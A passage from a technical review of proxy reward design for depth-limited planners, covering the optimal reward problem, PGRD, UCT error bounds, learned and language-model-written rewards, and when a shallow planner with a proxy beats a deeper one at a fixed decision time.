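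A second experiment used UCT in mazes where moves never fail, so outcomes aren't random, but a different error remains. UCT estimates an action's value by averaging the results of the trajectories that began with it, and the early trajectories include many bad moves. Suppose a state has one move worth 1 and three worth 0 because they lead into pits. UCT tries each move once before it uses its averages, so after four visits it values the state at 0.25 instead of 1. Sorg and colleagues call this search-control bias, because search control means choosing which actions to sample.

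The bias fades as trajectories accumulate, but the planner had only 100 per decision. The maze has 17 cells outside the pits, with four moves each, so trajectories spread evenly would sample each of these 68 moves only once or twice at any given depth. Much of a long trajectory is therefore close to random movement among pits, while V\* at its end is the value of perfect play from then on. A general reward can penalise a step towards a pit as soon as a trajectory includes it, which also steers later trajectories away from that step.

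Sorg and colleagues tested depths from 1 to 15, with 50 trials each. The general rewards again came close to the optimum at every depth. Tuned leaf values helped a planner of depth 5 more than one of depth 15, and the benefit of using V\* declined similarly. At depth 5, the tuned leaf values also did better than V\*. The best leaf evaluation therefore depends on the planner and is not always the true value of the state.

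Some of these results were easier to get than they look. A reward table with an entry for every action can reward the right move in each cell, and then a planner of depth 1 behaves optimally without any real planning. Sorg notes that a table used for the foraging bird has the same property. The result shows that the tuning found a good table for a world of 25 cells after tens of thousands of steps of practice. A designer couldn't write out such a table for Othello, but Sorg repeated the comparison there with UCT and a reward built from features that earlier programs had used to evaluate positions. He reports that the designed rewards had the advantage there too.

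The tuned leaf values in the sparse-sampling experiment are also a weak baseline. They did worse than the learned leaf values, although both were tables with one number per state. The tuning must therefore have missed the best leaf evaluation, which may explain part of the gap to the general rewards. The decline of V\* with depth is more convincing, because V\* involves no tuning. Still, Sorg and colleagues chose this maze, like the foraging worlds, because it exposes the planner's errors.

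### How much a bad leaf value costs

If the search is exact but the leaf values are wrong, mathematics can limit the damage. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018), a study of simulated robots that combine planning with learned leaf values, gives a bound for a planner that looks H steps ahead. Let ε be the largest error of the leaf evaluation at any state, compared with V\*. The loss is the difference between the discounted total of the best policy and that of the planner, and it satisfies

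```
loss ≤ 2 · γ^H · ε / (1 − γ^H)
```

The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which the chosen plan's leaf value is too high by ε and the best plan's is too low by ε. Both errors are H steps away, so the planner discounts them by γ^H. The agent can lose this much once every H steps, and adding up these losses gives the denominator.

One step of the proof assumes that the agent carries out all H steps of a plan before making a new one. But the robots in the study, like the other planners in this comparison, take one step and plan again. They could lose up to 2γ^H·ε at every step, so the safe bound for them is larger:

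```
loss ≤ 2 · γ^H · ε / (1 − γ)
```

This follows from the standard result for one-step planners, which the same paper states. To see the difference, suppose γ is 0.99 and rewards run from 0 to 1, so no policy can collect more than 100. Suppose also that the leaf values are off by at most 0.1.

| Planning depth H | Largest loss if the agent carries out whole plans | Largest loss if it replans every step |
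|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 18.1 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 12.1 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 7.3 |

For an agent that replans at every step, searching deeper reduces the guaranteed loss slowly. The agent must look 299 steps ahead to bring it down to 1. Without any leaf evaluation, ε could be as large as 100, and the required depth would be 986. With this discount, making the leaf values ten times as accurate saves about 229 steps of search. Since the computation needed for a full search grows exponentially with depth, even a mediocre leaf evaluation can help far more than a faster computer. These are worst-case figures, though, and a typical planner will lose much less.

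The robot experiments are consistent with the direction of the bound. A simulated humanoid had to stand up from lying on its back. With a short horizon and no leaf values, it quickly sat up but didn't find the remaining movements needed to stand. With learned leaf values, it stood up consistently. Even when the planner looked 64 steps ahead using only the leaf values, with no rewards along the way, the humanoid raised itself from the floor. Using the same leaf values one step at a time worked poorly, which suggests that they were useful but inaccurate. Changing the size of the humanoid's head made the old leaf values less accurate, and a longer horizon made up for some of that loss.

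These leaf values combined six neural networks' estimates of V\* in a way that gave extra credit to states where the networks disagreed. This extra credit encouraged the humanoid to explore while it was learning, so the gain over plain planning came partly from exploration.

The bound also treats ε as fixed, but an agent that learns its leaf values can make them less accurate. *TD-M(PC)2* (2025) describes one way this happens. The planner determines which states the agent visits, but the value function evaluates a different policy, which would often visit other states. The agent then collects too little data from those states to detect its errors there. The errors accumulate during training, and the planner amplifies them. Searching deeper reduces the weight of a leaf error but can't prevent the error from growing.

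### Errors inside the tree

The same arithmetic gives a different answer for a reward that is wrong at every step. If each reward inside the tree is off by up to δ, the score of a plan can be off by

```
δ · (1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1))  =  δ · (1 − γ^H) / (1 − γ)
```

which grows with depth. Keep γ at 0.99, and compare a leaf error of 0.1 with an error of only 0.001 in every reward. At depth 1, the leaf error can shift a plan's score by 0.099 and the reward error by 0.001. At depth 100, the leaf error can shift it by 0.037 and the reward error by 0.063. Looking further ahead replaces leaf values with rewards, which is an improvement only if the rewards are right.

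A proxy reward deliberately differs from the true reward, and a planner adds up these differences as it searches deeper. If the proxy is potential-based, the differences cancel except for a value at the leaf, which carries less weight as depth grows. Other proxies don't guarantee this cancellation. In Marble Maze, the general rewards worked at every depth, but Sorg and colleagues tuned a separate reward for each depth and did not test whether one tuned for a shallow planner would still work in a deeper one.

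## How is a good proxy reward found, and what does the search cost?

Designers find a good proxy by running the planner with candidate rewards and scoring the resulting behaviour on the true objective. If they try every combination of parameter values, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Gradient methods avoid this growth by calculating how a small change in the reward would change the planner's choices, but they can stop at a proxy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

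### Trying candidates

The optimal reward problem has one optimisation inside another, because the planner maximises each candidate reward while the designer looks for the best candidate. The designer usually has to run the agent to score a candidate, since the score depends on where the planner's mistakes lead. The total computing time is therefore

```
candidates × runs per candidate × decisions per run × decision time
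```

Suppose each decision takes a millisecond, and a designer tries ten values for each parameter and gives every candidate one run of 10,000 steps, the length Sorg and colleagues used to tune the foraging bird's reward.

| Reward parameters | Candidates | Decisions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100,000 | 100 seconds |
| 2 | 100 | 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100 million | 28 hours |
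| 6 | 1 million | 10 billion | 116 days |

Chance affects each run's score, so one run per candidate is often too few. Halving the typical error of the average score takes four times as many runs.

Grid search also tests mostly poor candidates. Evolutionary search, which Jain and colleagues used to find cost functions for driving, tests fewer of them by focusing on variations of candidates that scored well. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next candidate.

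Wei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Motion Control of High-Dimensional Musculoskeletal Systems with Hierarchical Model-Based Planning*, used Bayesian optimisation to tune the cost function of a planner that controls a simulated human body with 700 muscles and looks only 0.3 seconds ahead. To make the body kick a football, they tuned how heavily the planner weighs position errors in different body parts, and scored each set of weights on how closely the whole movement matched a reference. A hundred trials took about five hours, or a few minutes each, because the planner needs no training. A learning agent that they tested on standing and walking needed at least a day of training, so a hundred such trials in a row would take more than three months.

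This search fits the cost function to the planner's limits because it scores what the short-horizon planner does over the whole movement. Wei and colleagues also tuned the cost function for walking, which raised the simulated human's speed from 0.79 to 1.24 metres per second and a simulated ostrich's from 0.90 to 2.08. These gains are harder to interpret because the original cost function penalised any departure from 1 metre per second, so some of the gain may come from no longer holding the walker to that target.

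### Treating the reward as part of the policy

*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) introduced policy gradient for reward design (PGRD), which replaces separate trials by improving the reward function while the agent acts. A planner turns a reward function into behaviour by a fixed procedure, so the numbers in the reward function are indirectly parameters of the agent's policy. Standard methods for improving a policy can therefore improve the reward function.

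A planner that always takes the best-scoring action is awkward for this purpose. A tiny change in the reward usually leaves its choice the same, and occasionally flips it. PGRD therefore passes the planner's scores through a soft-max, which gives every action some probability:

```
μ(a | s) = exp(τ·Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(τ·Q(s, b))
```

A larger τ makes the agent choose the best-scoring action more often. Let θ stand for the reward parameters and U(θ) for the designer's average score. The probability of a history h is a product of the agent's action probabilities μ and the environment's own probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms don't depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient:

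```
∇U(θ) = E[ U_O(h) · Σ_t ∇ log μ(a_t | s_t) ]
```

This means that the designer doesn't have to know how the environment works to estimate the gradient. It is enough to watch the agent act, and to know how each action's probability depends on θ. For the soft-max, that is

```
∇ log μ(a | s) = τ · [ ∇Q(s, a) − Σ_b μ(b | s) · ∇Q(s, b) ]
```

The remaining piece is ∇Q, the effect of the reward parameters on the planner's scores. It follows the same recursion as planning:

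```
∇Q_d(s, a) = ∇R(s, a) + γ · Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · ∇Q_{d−1}(s′, b*)
```

Here b\* is the action the planner currently rates best in s′. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as "this step goes right", the gradient of a score consists of the expected discounted total of each feature along the plan the planner would follow. The planner can add up these totals while it computes the scores, and the extra work grows only linearly with the number of parameters.

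### One update in the corridor

PGRD doesn't wait for complete histories. It keeps a fading sum z of recent gradients and changes the parameters after every step:

```
z ← β·z + ∇ log μ(a | s)
θ ← θ + α·(r·z − λ·θ)
```

The reward r in the second line is the designer's, even though the planner chose the action using the proxy. α is the step size, β sets how slowly old gradients fade, and λ pulls the parameters back towards zero so that they stay bounded.

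Suppose the corridor agent has a planning depth of 1 and gets a bonus of θ for each step right, where θ starts at 0. τ is 1, β is 0.9, α is 0.1 and λ is 0. The agent starts in cell 7, with z at 0, and makes five moves.

| Cell | Move | Probability of the move | ∇ log μ | z afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | left | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| 7 | right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
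| 8 | right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 9 | right | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.09 |

For the first four moves r is 0, so θ doesn't change. The fifth move reaches the food, r is 1, and θ rises to 0.1 × 1.09, or about 0.11. In a cell where the food is out of range, the probability of going right is now 53% instead of 50%. The last move contributes less to this increase than the earlier moves right because the food was already within the planner's range, so it was already likely to go right.

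The example also shows that the method has nothing to learn from until the agent first finds the food by chance, because every r before then is 0.

### What convergence guarantees

Sorg and colleagues prove that the reward parameters converge to a set of stable points, where the estimated gradient and the λ term cancel out. The proof assumes that the model is fixed, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the agent's long-run behaviour does not depend on where it starts, and the parameters never exactly equal a value at which the planner's choice changes.

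A stable point is typically a local optimum, so a very different reward could be much better. The theorem also gives no convergence rate. With β below 1, the estimated gradient only approximates the true one, because it gives too little credit to actions whose rewards come much later. The experiments don't meet all the conditions, because they used a constant step size and set λ to 0, and in two of the four the agent was still learning its model.

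The choice of reward parameters limits what the method can find. If the reward has a separate number for every state and action, then for any policy there is a reward that makes the planner produce it, even if the planner's model is wrong. Gros and Zanon's formula for correcting a wrong model gives such a reward if the designer replaces the true long-run costs with any desired scores.

### Results in small worlds

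Sorg and colleagues tested both a full reward table and a compact reward in the bird's maze. In these tests, a planner at depth 0 considers only the reward for the action itself, which corresponds to depth 1 in the corridor. With a visible worm, the table has 135 entries, one for each of five actions in 27 situations, which is far too many for a grid search. Yet agents with a table approached the best possible score within 5,000 steps of a single lifetime, even without look-ahead.

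The compact reward had four parameters, including bonuses for places and actions the bird had not tried recently. At depths 3 to 5 it reached the best possible score sooner than the table did, but at depths less than 3 it did not reach that score. A small reward is quicker to tune, but the planner has to look further ahead to find good behaviour.

When the bird's model left out the walls between corridors, tuning the table took more than ten times as long. The agent at depth 0 learned fastest because it never used the model. Deeper planners eventually recovered too, but they first had to find rewards that cancelled the effects of the missing walls.

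A fourth test used the two-jointed swinging arm, this time with a planner and a perfect model. The reward had 13 parameters. Searching a grid of ten values per parameter would take about three million years at the rates in the first table. PGRD improved the score within 50,000 steps, and an agent that planned at depth 6 with an adapted reward did better than one that adapted its reward without look-ahead.

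However, Sorg and colleagues still used some trial and error. For the foraging tests, they tried a range of values, including six for β, and chose the best α and β for each depth. A full account of the search would include the runs used to test these values.

### Atari games and the price of a learned bonus

The Atari study replaced these hand-made features with a neural network. Guo and colleagues gave the network the last four screen images, and it produced a bonus for each action. To train it, they needed the gradient of UCT's scores. Each score is an average over trajectories, so if n trajectories began with an action, raising one reward at depth h in one of them by 1 raises the action's score by γ^h/n. Backpropagation then passes the gradient back to the network's weights.

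The original PGRD's gradient estimates were so noisy that these weights could diverge. Guo and colleagues reduced the noise by subtracting the running average reward from each r, so that a reward near the average no longer reinforces the actions before it.

Running the network raised the decision time from 200 to 300 milliseconds. To check whether plain UCT could use the extra time better, Guo and colleagues doubled either the length or the number of its trajectories. Both versions took slightly more time per decision than UCT with the learned bonus, which beat the better of the two in 15 of the 25 games.

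| Game | Plain UCT | Twice the length | Twice the trajectories | Learned bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star Gunner | 21,050 | 33,000 | 22,755 | 826,785 |
| Q\*Bert | 2,706 | 6,444 | 4,456 | 47,599 |
| Breakout | 48 | 516 | 79 | 746 |
| Space Invaders | 1,488 | 2,154 | 1,516 | 1,824 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 99,728 | 77,211 | 60,353 |

*Average scores over 20 games, from the study by Guo and colleagues.*

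In Asterix, the bonus multiplied plain UCT's score by five, but longer trajectories multiplied it by more than eight. Beating the same planner without a bonus is therefore weak evidence that the bonus was the best use of the time. The 15 wins are stronger evidence, although the study didn't test the natural alternative, a neural network that evaluates the leaves.

The comparison also leaves out training, which lasted for up to 5,000 games or a million steps, whichever came first. If every step needed a 300-millisecond decision, a million steps would take about 83 hours for a single title such as Q\*Bert. That much training time is easier to justify if the designer wants to play thousands of games of Q\*Bert rather than one.

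### Reusing rewards across tasks

An agent with many related tasks can use the proxies it found on earlier tasks to reduce the search on later ones. In Guo, Singh and Lewis's *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents* (2013), the agent learns to predict a good proxy from the parameters of a task's objective. At the end of each task, it stores those parameters and the proxy that PGRD reached. For a new task, it estimates a starting proxy from the stored pairs, giving more weight to similar tasks, and PGRD continues from there.

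They tested this in a small maze with food at the ends of corridors and a shelter that breaks at random. Each task sets a reward for eating and a penalty for every step with a broken shelter. The proxy adds one number to this objective, a bonus or penalty for visiting places the agent has not been to recently. UCT planned with 500 trajectories of depth 2, too short to find distant food reliably. Each agent went through sequences of 200 tasks.

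The agent with the learned mapping did best whether tasks lasted 50, 200 or 500 steps on average. An agent that kept its last proxy did better than one that started afresh when tasks were short, but worse when they were long. Keeping the old proxy saves time if the next task is similar, but otherwise the agent has to unlearn it.

Guo and colleagues also varied the depth and the number of trajectories to compare agents at equal decision times. At every decision time they tested, the best agent used the mapping, even counting the mapping's overhead. Here the adaptation happened while the agent was doing its tasks, so the reward it lost during tuning also counted.

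A brute-force search found the best proxy for each of 100 tasks, for comparison with what the mapping had learned. With the largest penalty for a broken shelter, the best coefficient jumps from −0.96 to 0.40 as the reward for eating rises from 0.7 to 0.8, so the agent should suddenly switch from staying near the shelter to exploring. After 50 tasks, the mapping gave 0.07 and 0.11 for those two cases, which smoothed over the jump and got the sign of the first coefficient wrong. The mapping captured the general pattern, but a new task near such a switch still needs tuning.

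The mapping also worked best in a simulated computer network, where tasks differed in their objectives, data packet destinations, or both. A method that reused whole policies came second when only the objective changed. In both environments, though, the agent knew the rules and the tasks came from one family, so the results are weak evidence of how well the mapping would work on unfamiliar tasks.

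### Copying a deeper planner

If a deeper planner can run before deployment but is too slow to use during it, the designer can train the shallow planner's proxy reward to reproduce the deeper planner's choices. *ZipMPC* (Rickenbach, Lahoud and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to adjust the cost function of a short-horizon controller for racing cars. In each training situation, the short-horizon controller and a long-horizon one both plan a route, and the method updates the network to bring the first few steps of the two plans closer together.

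The network's input includes the track's curvature beyond the short planner's horizon, so the cost function can depend on the track ahead. Rickenbach and colleagues compared the network with a single fixed correction that they found by Bayesian optimisation.

| Short horizon (steps) | Long horizon (steps) | Original cost | Fixed correction | Correction from the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 0.194 | 0.089 | 0.065 |
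| 5 | 25 | 0.203 | 0.150 | 0.068 |
| 10 | 18 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 25 | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.043 |

*Average difference from the long-horizon controller over the first five steps, from 1,000 starting points. Lower is better.*

The fixed correction barely helped the ten-step planner, probably because no single change to the cost function suits both a straight and a sharp bend. The network's correction cut the error by about 30% to 50%. In simulation with the simpler of two car models, the corrected controller's lap times came close to those of the long-horizon controller. The corrected controller also finished laps in difficult cases where the original short-horizon one failed.

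This approach fits the cost function directly to a short horizon, and it doesn't need a full drive to judge each change. But it aims to reproduce the behaviour of its teacher, the long-horizon controller, including any faults. It can also fail when there are several good answers. *ZipDrift* (2026) considers an obstacle that a car can pass on either side. One good correction moves the car left in advance and another moves it right, but the average of the two doesn't prepare it to pass on either side.

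### Rewards that speed up learning

Much recent work on reward design aims instead to help an agent learn a good policy with less experience. In the doctoral dissertation *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) says a designed reward should be easy for people to understand, give the learner useful feedback, and leave the best policy unchanged. In two of the dissertation's three methods, a teacher who already knows the best policy writes the reward, and in one of these the teacher keeps adapting it to the learner's current policy. In the third method, the agent designs its own reward as it learns.

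A reward that leaves the best policy unchanged makes sense for a learner that will eventually find that policy, but it guarantees little for a planner whose horizon is always short. Giving the agent unlimited experience is one way to test whether a reward speeds up learning or makes up for a short horizon. A reward that only speeds up learning will stop helping, while one that makes up for a short horizon, like the bird's bonus, will still help.

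In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) come closer to the optimal reward problem, which inspired their method. An outer search adjusts how a learner combines the true objective with the designer's hints, and scores the result on the true objective alone. They show that the right combination can correct permanent biases in common learning algorithms. The search also favors rewards that let the learner do well with a small discount factor, which gives little weight to the distant future. These rewards fit the agent's limits, but the agent is a learner and does no look-ahead search.

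### Rewards written by language models

Designers can now use language models to generate candidate rewards. In Eureka (Ma et al., 2023), a language model reads the code of a simulated environment and writes reward functions as code. The system trains an agent with each one, and the model revises the best using statistics from training. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

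A language model can start from sensible guesses, which avoids searching most of the grid. But testing each guess takes a lot of computation. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out that every call to the language model in such systems leads to a full training run with thousands of updates. Eureka also needs a measure of success to rank its candidates, so the designer still has to write down the true objective.

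Eureka's successors try to get more from each run. *RDA* (2026) has a model examine images of the agent's behaviour to diagnose what went wrong, where Eureka uses only numerical statistics. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organises candidate reward functions as a tree and uses a version of UCT to choose which to develop next. The language model may then change a component, adjust the weights, borrow from high-scoring candidates, reason from the history of earlier changes or try something different. Each new reward function requires another training run, and its score on the task guides the next choice. *RF-Agent* reports better results than earlier language-model methods on 17 simulated control tasks.

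RF-Agent uses tree search only to design the reward, and the finished agent follows a learned policy without planning. RF-Agent and Eureka mainly make learning easier. *Text2Touch* (2025) states this aim in its prompt for robot hands, which requests a reward that "will help the agent learn the task". Still, RF-Agent trains every candidate for a fixed number of steps and keeps the ones that score best. It could therefore also select rewards that correct lasting faults in the learning algorithm, and its search doesn't separate this effect from easier learning.

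Language to Rewards, another 2023 system that the survey describes, uses a language model to turn a conversational instruction into a reward for a model predictive controller. The reward is mainly meant to express what the user wants. To also fit it to the controller's short horizon, a designer would have to score the resulting movements and revise the reward, as Wei and colleagues did with their numerical weights.

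## With a fixed time per decision, when does a shallow planner with a proxy beat a deeper one on the true objective?

The shallow planner with a proxy usually wins when the decision time is too short for the deeper planner to reach the rewards that matter. With more time, the deeper planner finds those rewards without a proxy, and the proxy's overhead becomes a disadvantage. The crossover budget is the decision time at which the deeper planner starts to win. It depends on the task and on whether the designer counts the computation used to find the proxy.

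### Charging the search to the agent

Many of the gains described so far are weak mitigation, because the comparison ignores the cost of finding the proxy. Bratman and colleagues define it formally for a planner whose settings stay the same. Let U(A, R) be the average score, on the designer's objective, of a planner A that maximises R. The best proxy R\* weakly mitigates the planner's limits if

```
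U(A, R*)  >  U(A, R_O)
```

where R_O is the true objective.

For strong mitigation, the planner's settings can vary too. Let A(θ) be a planner on the true objective with settings θ, such as its depth. Let C+A(θ) be the same planner together with a critic, a part of the agent that searches for a good reward while the agent acts. Both agents must finish each decision within a time τ. The critic strongly mitigates the limits of this family of planners if

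```
max { U(C+A(θ)) : time(C+A(θ)) ≤ τ }  >  max { U(A(θ)) : time(A(θ)) ≤ τ }
```

Each planner uses the settings that suit it best. If the critic takes as much time as two levels of search, a depth-5 planner with a critic has to beat a depth-7 planner without one. The score is an average over the agent's whole run, so it includes the reward the agent loses while the critic tries out bad candidates. It still doesn't count the designer's work in choosing the candidates.

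### Critics that choose rewards

Bratman and colleagues propose an architecture that nests the search for good actions inside a search for a good reward function. At every step, the critic receives the current state and the designer's reward for the last action, then selects a reward function to maximize the true objective. The planner searches ahead with that function and acts.

The simplest critics treat choosing among candidate rewards as a bandit problem, like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The corridor shows why the critic's choice is harder. Suppose a critic has to choose for a depth-1 planner between food alone, a bonus for steps to the right and a bonus for steps to the left. It can't judge a candidate by the next reward, because all three earn 0 almost everywhere. Trying the bonus for steps to the left also moves the agent back towards cell 0, so the next candidate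 starts from a worse position. And if the planner is still learning its model, the same candidate can do better or worse later.

A bandit critic therefore has to keep each candidate for a while and judge it by its average score. The right period isn't known in advance, so AtEase, the main bandit method in the experiments, searches for it as it runs. Bratman and colleagues derive a guarantee that, with high probability, a critic of this kind brings the agent's average score within a chosen margin of what the same planner would get with the best candidate. The number of steps needed is polynomial in several quantities, including how long the agent has to act before its average settles. But the guarantee only compares planners with identical settings, so it doesn't establish whether a deeper planner on the true objective would have done better.

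AtEase needs a short list of candidates. For rewards with continuous coefficients, Bratman and colleagues use the gradient method PGRD as the critic.

While these critics look for a single reward to use in every state, a state-dependent critic learns which reward to use in each state. If the planner sees the full state and its model is fixed, the probability of each action it takes depends only on the state and the reward it is given. The critic's problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process in which its actions are reward functions and its own reward is the designer's reward. Bratman and colleagues solve it with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run score of each choice in each state and updates the estimate after every step.

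### Crossovers in small worlds

The smallest test world is a grid of five by three cells with three corridors. Food worth 1 lies at the end of one corridor and reappears at the end of another once the agent eats it. Each corridor also ends in an unlimited supply of food worth 0.01 per helping. A planner whose lookahead reaches only this small food has a reason to stay and keep eating it.

The proxy added three terms to the true objective: one for places the agent had not visited recently, one for actions it had rarely tried, and one for its distance from the large food. PGRD could use any coefficients, but the bandit critics chose each one from five values, which gave 125 candidates. A run lasted 20,000 steps, so an equal split would have given each candidate 160 steps.

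With a planning depth of 5, every agent with a critic collected more over the run than the depth-5 planner on the true objective. Bratman and colleagues also compared agents at equal decision times, using depths from 3 to 11. The agents with critics did better when decisions took less than about 0.22 ms each, and a deeper planner without a critic did better above that. At depth 11, the planner on the true objective behaved optimally, so a critic could only add computation time.

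Searching deeper probably took little extra time in this world. Decision times in the comparison range only from about 0.15 to 0.30 ms, although a full search tree with five actions is at least 390,000 times as large at depth 11 as at depth 3. The world has only 45 combinations of agent and food position, few enough for a planner to store its results. In a world too large for that, each extra level would take longer to search, and a planner using the true objective would need more time per decision to catch up with the shallow planner using the proxy.

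The next world was a larger foraging grid with pits that send the agent back to a random place in the top row. The planner, UCT, used depths of 5, 15 or 35 and between 50 and 1,000 trajectories per decision. A term for the model's prediction errors replaced the distance to the food. When UCT had a correct model, the agents with critics did better than those without at less than about 8 ms per decision.

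Another version put dark rooms between the corridors, which made the model wrong for the same reason as in the bird's dark-room world. The agent with the PGRD critic did significantly better below 2 ms per decision. This crossover came earlier than the one with a correct model, even though deeper search can't repair a wrong model. But the dark rooms also affect how much there is to gain from planning, so comparing the two crossovers doesn't isolate the effect of the model's error.

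Bratman and colleagues tested the state-dependent critic in the taxi task, a standard problem on a five-by-five grid. The taxi has to pick up a passenger at one of four locations and deliver them to any of the four, occasionally the same one. The reward is 1 for a correct delivery, −0.5 for a wrong drop-off and −0.05 for every other step. The planner was a relative of UCT that learns values from simulated trajectories instead of building a tree.

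The critic had 36 simple rewards to choose from. There was one for each of the 25 taxi positions and one for each of the five places the passenger can be, including the taxi. Five more put different weights on places not visited recently, and the last was the true objective. The critic could divide a trip into stages by rewarding first reaching the passenger's corner, then having the passenger aboard, then reaching the destination. A planner with a short horizon can complete each stage even when the delivery is beyond its horizon.

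With a correct model and less than about 4 ms per decision, the agent with the Q-learning critic did much better than the planner using the true objective. The AtEase critic did poorly because none of the 36 rewards is much use for a whole trip. For instance, a reward for being at the pickup corner keeps the taxi there after the passenger has got in. Tests with UCT as the planner gave similar results.

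| World | Planner | Crossover with a given model | Result with a learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger foraging grid | UCT | 8 ms | Proxy ahead at all times tested |
| Dark rooms | UCT | 2 ms (wrong model) | Proxy ahead at all times tested |
| Taxi | Value learning from simulated trips | 4 ms | State-dependent critic did poorly |

*Decision times below which the agent with a critic did better, from the experiments of Bratman and colleagues.*

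These times are for 2012 computers. On a machine ten times as fast, the 8 ms crossover would come at about 0.8 ms.

Exploration, rather than a short horizon, explains the results with learned models. In the foraging worlds, the proxies rewarded the agent for continuing to explore, which improved its model sooner. Even at the largest decision times, having to learn the model lowered the scores of the agents with critics much less than it lowered the score of the planner without one. That planner explored only by taking a random action 10% of the time, so a better exploration method might have closed some of the gap without changing the reward.

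In the taxi task, learning the model had the opposite effect. Bratman and colleagues suggest that the planner's behaviour kept changing as its model improved, which made the Q-learning critic's estimates unreliable. A reward that seemed useless with a bad model might have worked once the model improved.

### Othello

Othello was the only large problem in the study. Bratman and colleagues used the standard board and a smaller six-by-six one. The agent scored 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. Its opponent was always UCT with a depth of 20 and 100 trajectories. The agent also planned with UCT, choosing moves for both sides in its simulations. The experiment covered 20 combinations of depth and number of trajectories.

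Each square of the board had a weight, which the proxy added if the square held a black piece and subtracted if it held a white one. PGRD adjusted the weights while the agent played. Computing these rewards and their gradients took a lot of computation. At depth 25 with 500 trajectories, the agent with the critic needed nearly twice as much time per decision as the agent without one.

Even so, the agent with the critic won more at equal decision times, because it needed less search depth and fewer trajectories. Its results also depended less on the exact settings. The evaluation ran for 12 trials of 30,000 games, with the agent playing black in half of the trials and white in the rest. Bratman and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards helped the agent evaluate the final positions and directed the samples towards better moves. They report no budget at which the true objective overtook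 the proxy in Othello, but it should with enough time, because UCT's choices approach perfect play.

### How much depth a proxy costs

Simple arithmetic shows why a proxy can double the time per evaluation and still win. Suppose there are b actions, each with one certain result, so a full search to depth d evaluates b^d sequences. If the proxy makes every evaluation k times as expensive, a search with the proxy to depth d′ takes as long as a search without it to depth d when

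```
k · b^d′ = b^d,   which gives   d′ = d − log_b(k)
```

The faster the search tree grows, the less depth a planner gives up to use a proxy that takes longer to compute. With two actions, doubling the computing time per node reduces the search depth by exactly one level. With five actions, doubling it reduces the depth by 0.43 levels, and even a tenfold increase reduces it by only 1.43. With four actions and three possible outcomes for each, the tree grows twelvefold per level, and doubling the time reduces the depth by 0.28 levels.

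In Kocsis and Szepesvári's tests, UCT's exponent was only half that of a full search, so halving the number of trajectories reduces UCT's depth by twice as much as a full search's, or 0.86 levels with five actions.

If one evaluation on the true objective takes one unit of time in the corridor, a search to depth d takes 2^d units. Adding the bonus of 0.01 for each step to the right doubles the time per evaluation.

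| Units per decision | True objective: depth | Steps to the food | Proxy: depth | Steps to the food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 91 | 0 | 110 |
| 4 | 2 | 74 | 1 | 10 |
| 32 | 5 | 35 | 1 | 10 |
| 512 | 9 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

With 2 units of time per decision, the agent does worse with the proxy because it doesn't have time to look even one step ahead with it. With 4 units, the agent reaches the food in 10 steps using the proxy and in 74 using the true objective. It needs 1,024 units, or 256 times as much time, to reach the food in 10 steps using the true objective. No route is shorter than 10 steps, so more time would not let it beat the proxy.

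The planner using the proxy stays at depth 1 in every row after the first, even when there is time to search deeper, because at depth 3 this bonus stops the agent from ever eating. A designer with more time per decision has to leave most of it unused or find a different proxy.

### Spreading the search over many decisions

So far the corridor example has not counted the search for the proxy. Suppose the designer used 1,000,000 units to try out candidates. If the agent then makes N decisions with the chosen proxy, the search adds 1,000,000/N units per decision to the 4 units for planning.

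| Decisions with the proxy | Search cost per decision | Total per decision | Steps with the proxy | Steps on the true objective for the same total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,004 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,004 | 10 | 11 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 59 |

Over 1,000 decisions, the proxy saves the agent one step per trip. A designer who can accept the extra step would use a depth-9 search on the true objective, which uses 512 units per decision instead of the proxy's 1,004. Over 100,000 decisions, the proxy is far better. The proxy's total then allows only a depth-3 search on the true objective, with which the agent takes almost six times as long to reach the food as it does with the proxy.

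To match the proxy's 10 steps exactly, the true objective needs 1,024 units per decision, or 1,020 more than planning with the proxy. The proxy is therefore cheaper from the 981st decision on, since 1,000,000/1,020 is just over 980. In general, if S is the cost of the search, the break-even point is

```
N = S / (b^d − k · b^d′)
```

where d is the depth at which the true objective matches the proxy. A proxy that replaces only one or two levels of a small tree needs a very long working life to pay for itself.

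Whether this calculation is the right one depends on what limits the agent. If the limit is total computation, the designer can use it to search for a proxy or to plan more deeply. If the limit is a deadline for each decision, searching for a proxy beforehand takes nothing away from planning. A car that must steer within a few milliseconds can't use computation that the designer saved the month before. Bratman and colleagues note that weak mitigation can have practical benefits when the agent uses the discovered reward for long enough to spread out the computation used to find it. With a deadline, weak mitigation can matter even sooner, provided the planner with the proxy meets the deadline and the designer has enough computing time beforehand.

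The experiments don't measure the effect of searching for a reward separately from that of planning, because the critic works throughout the run. In the small foraging world, the planner that had the best reward from the start collected more than any agent that had to find one. In a run much longer than 20,000 steps, the early losses from searching would matter less, and the crossover would probably move in the proxy's favour.

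### How strong the evidence is

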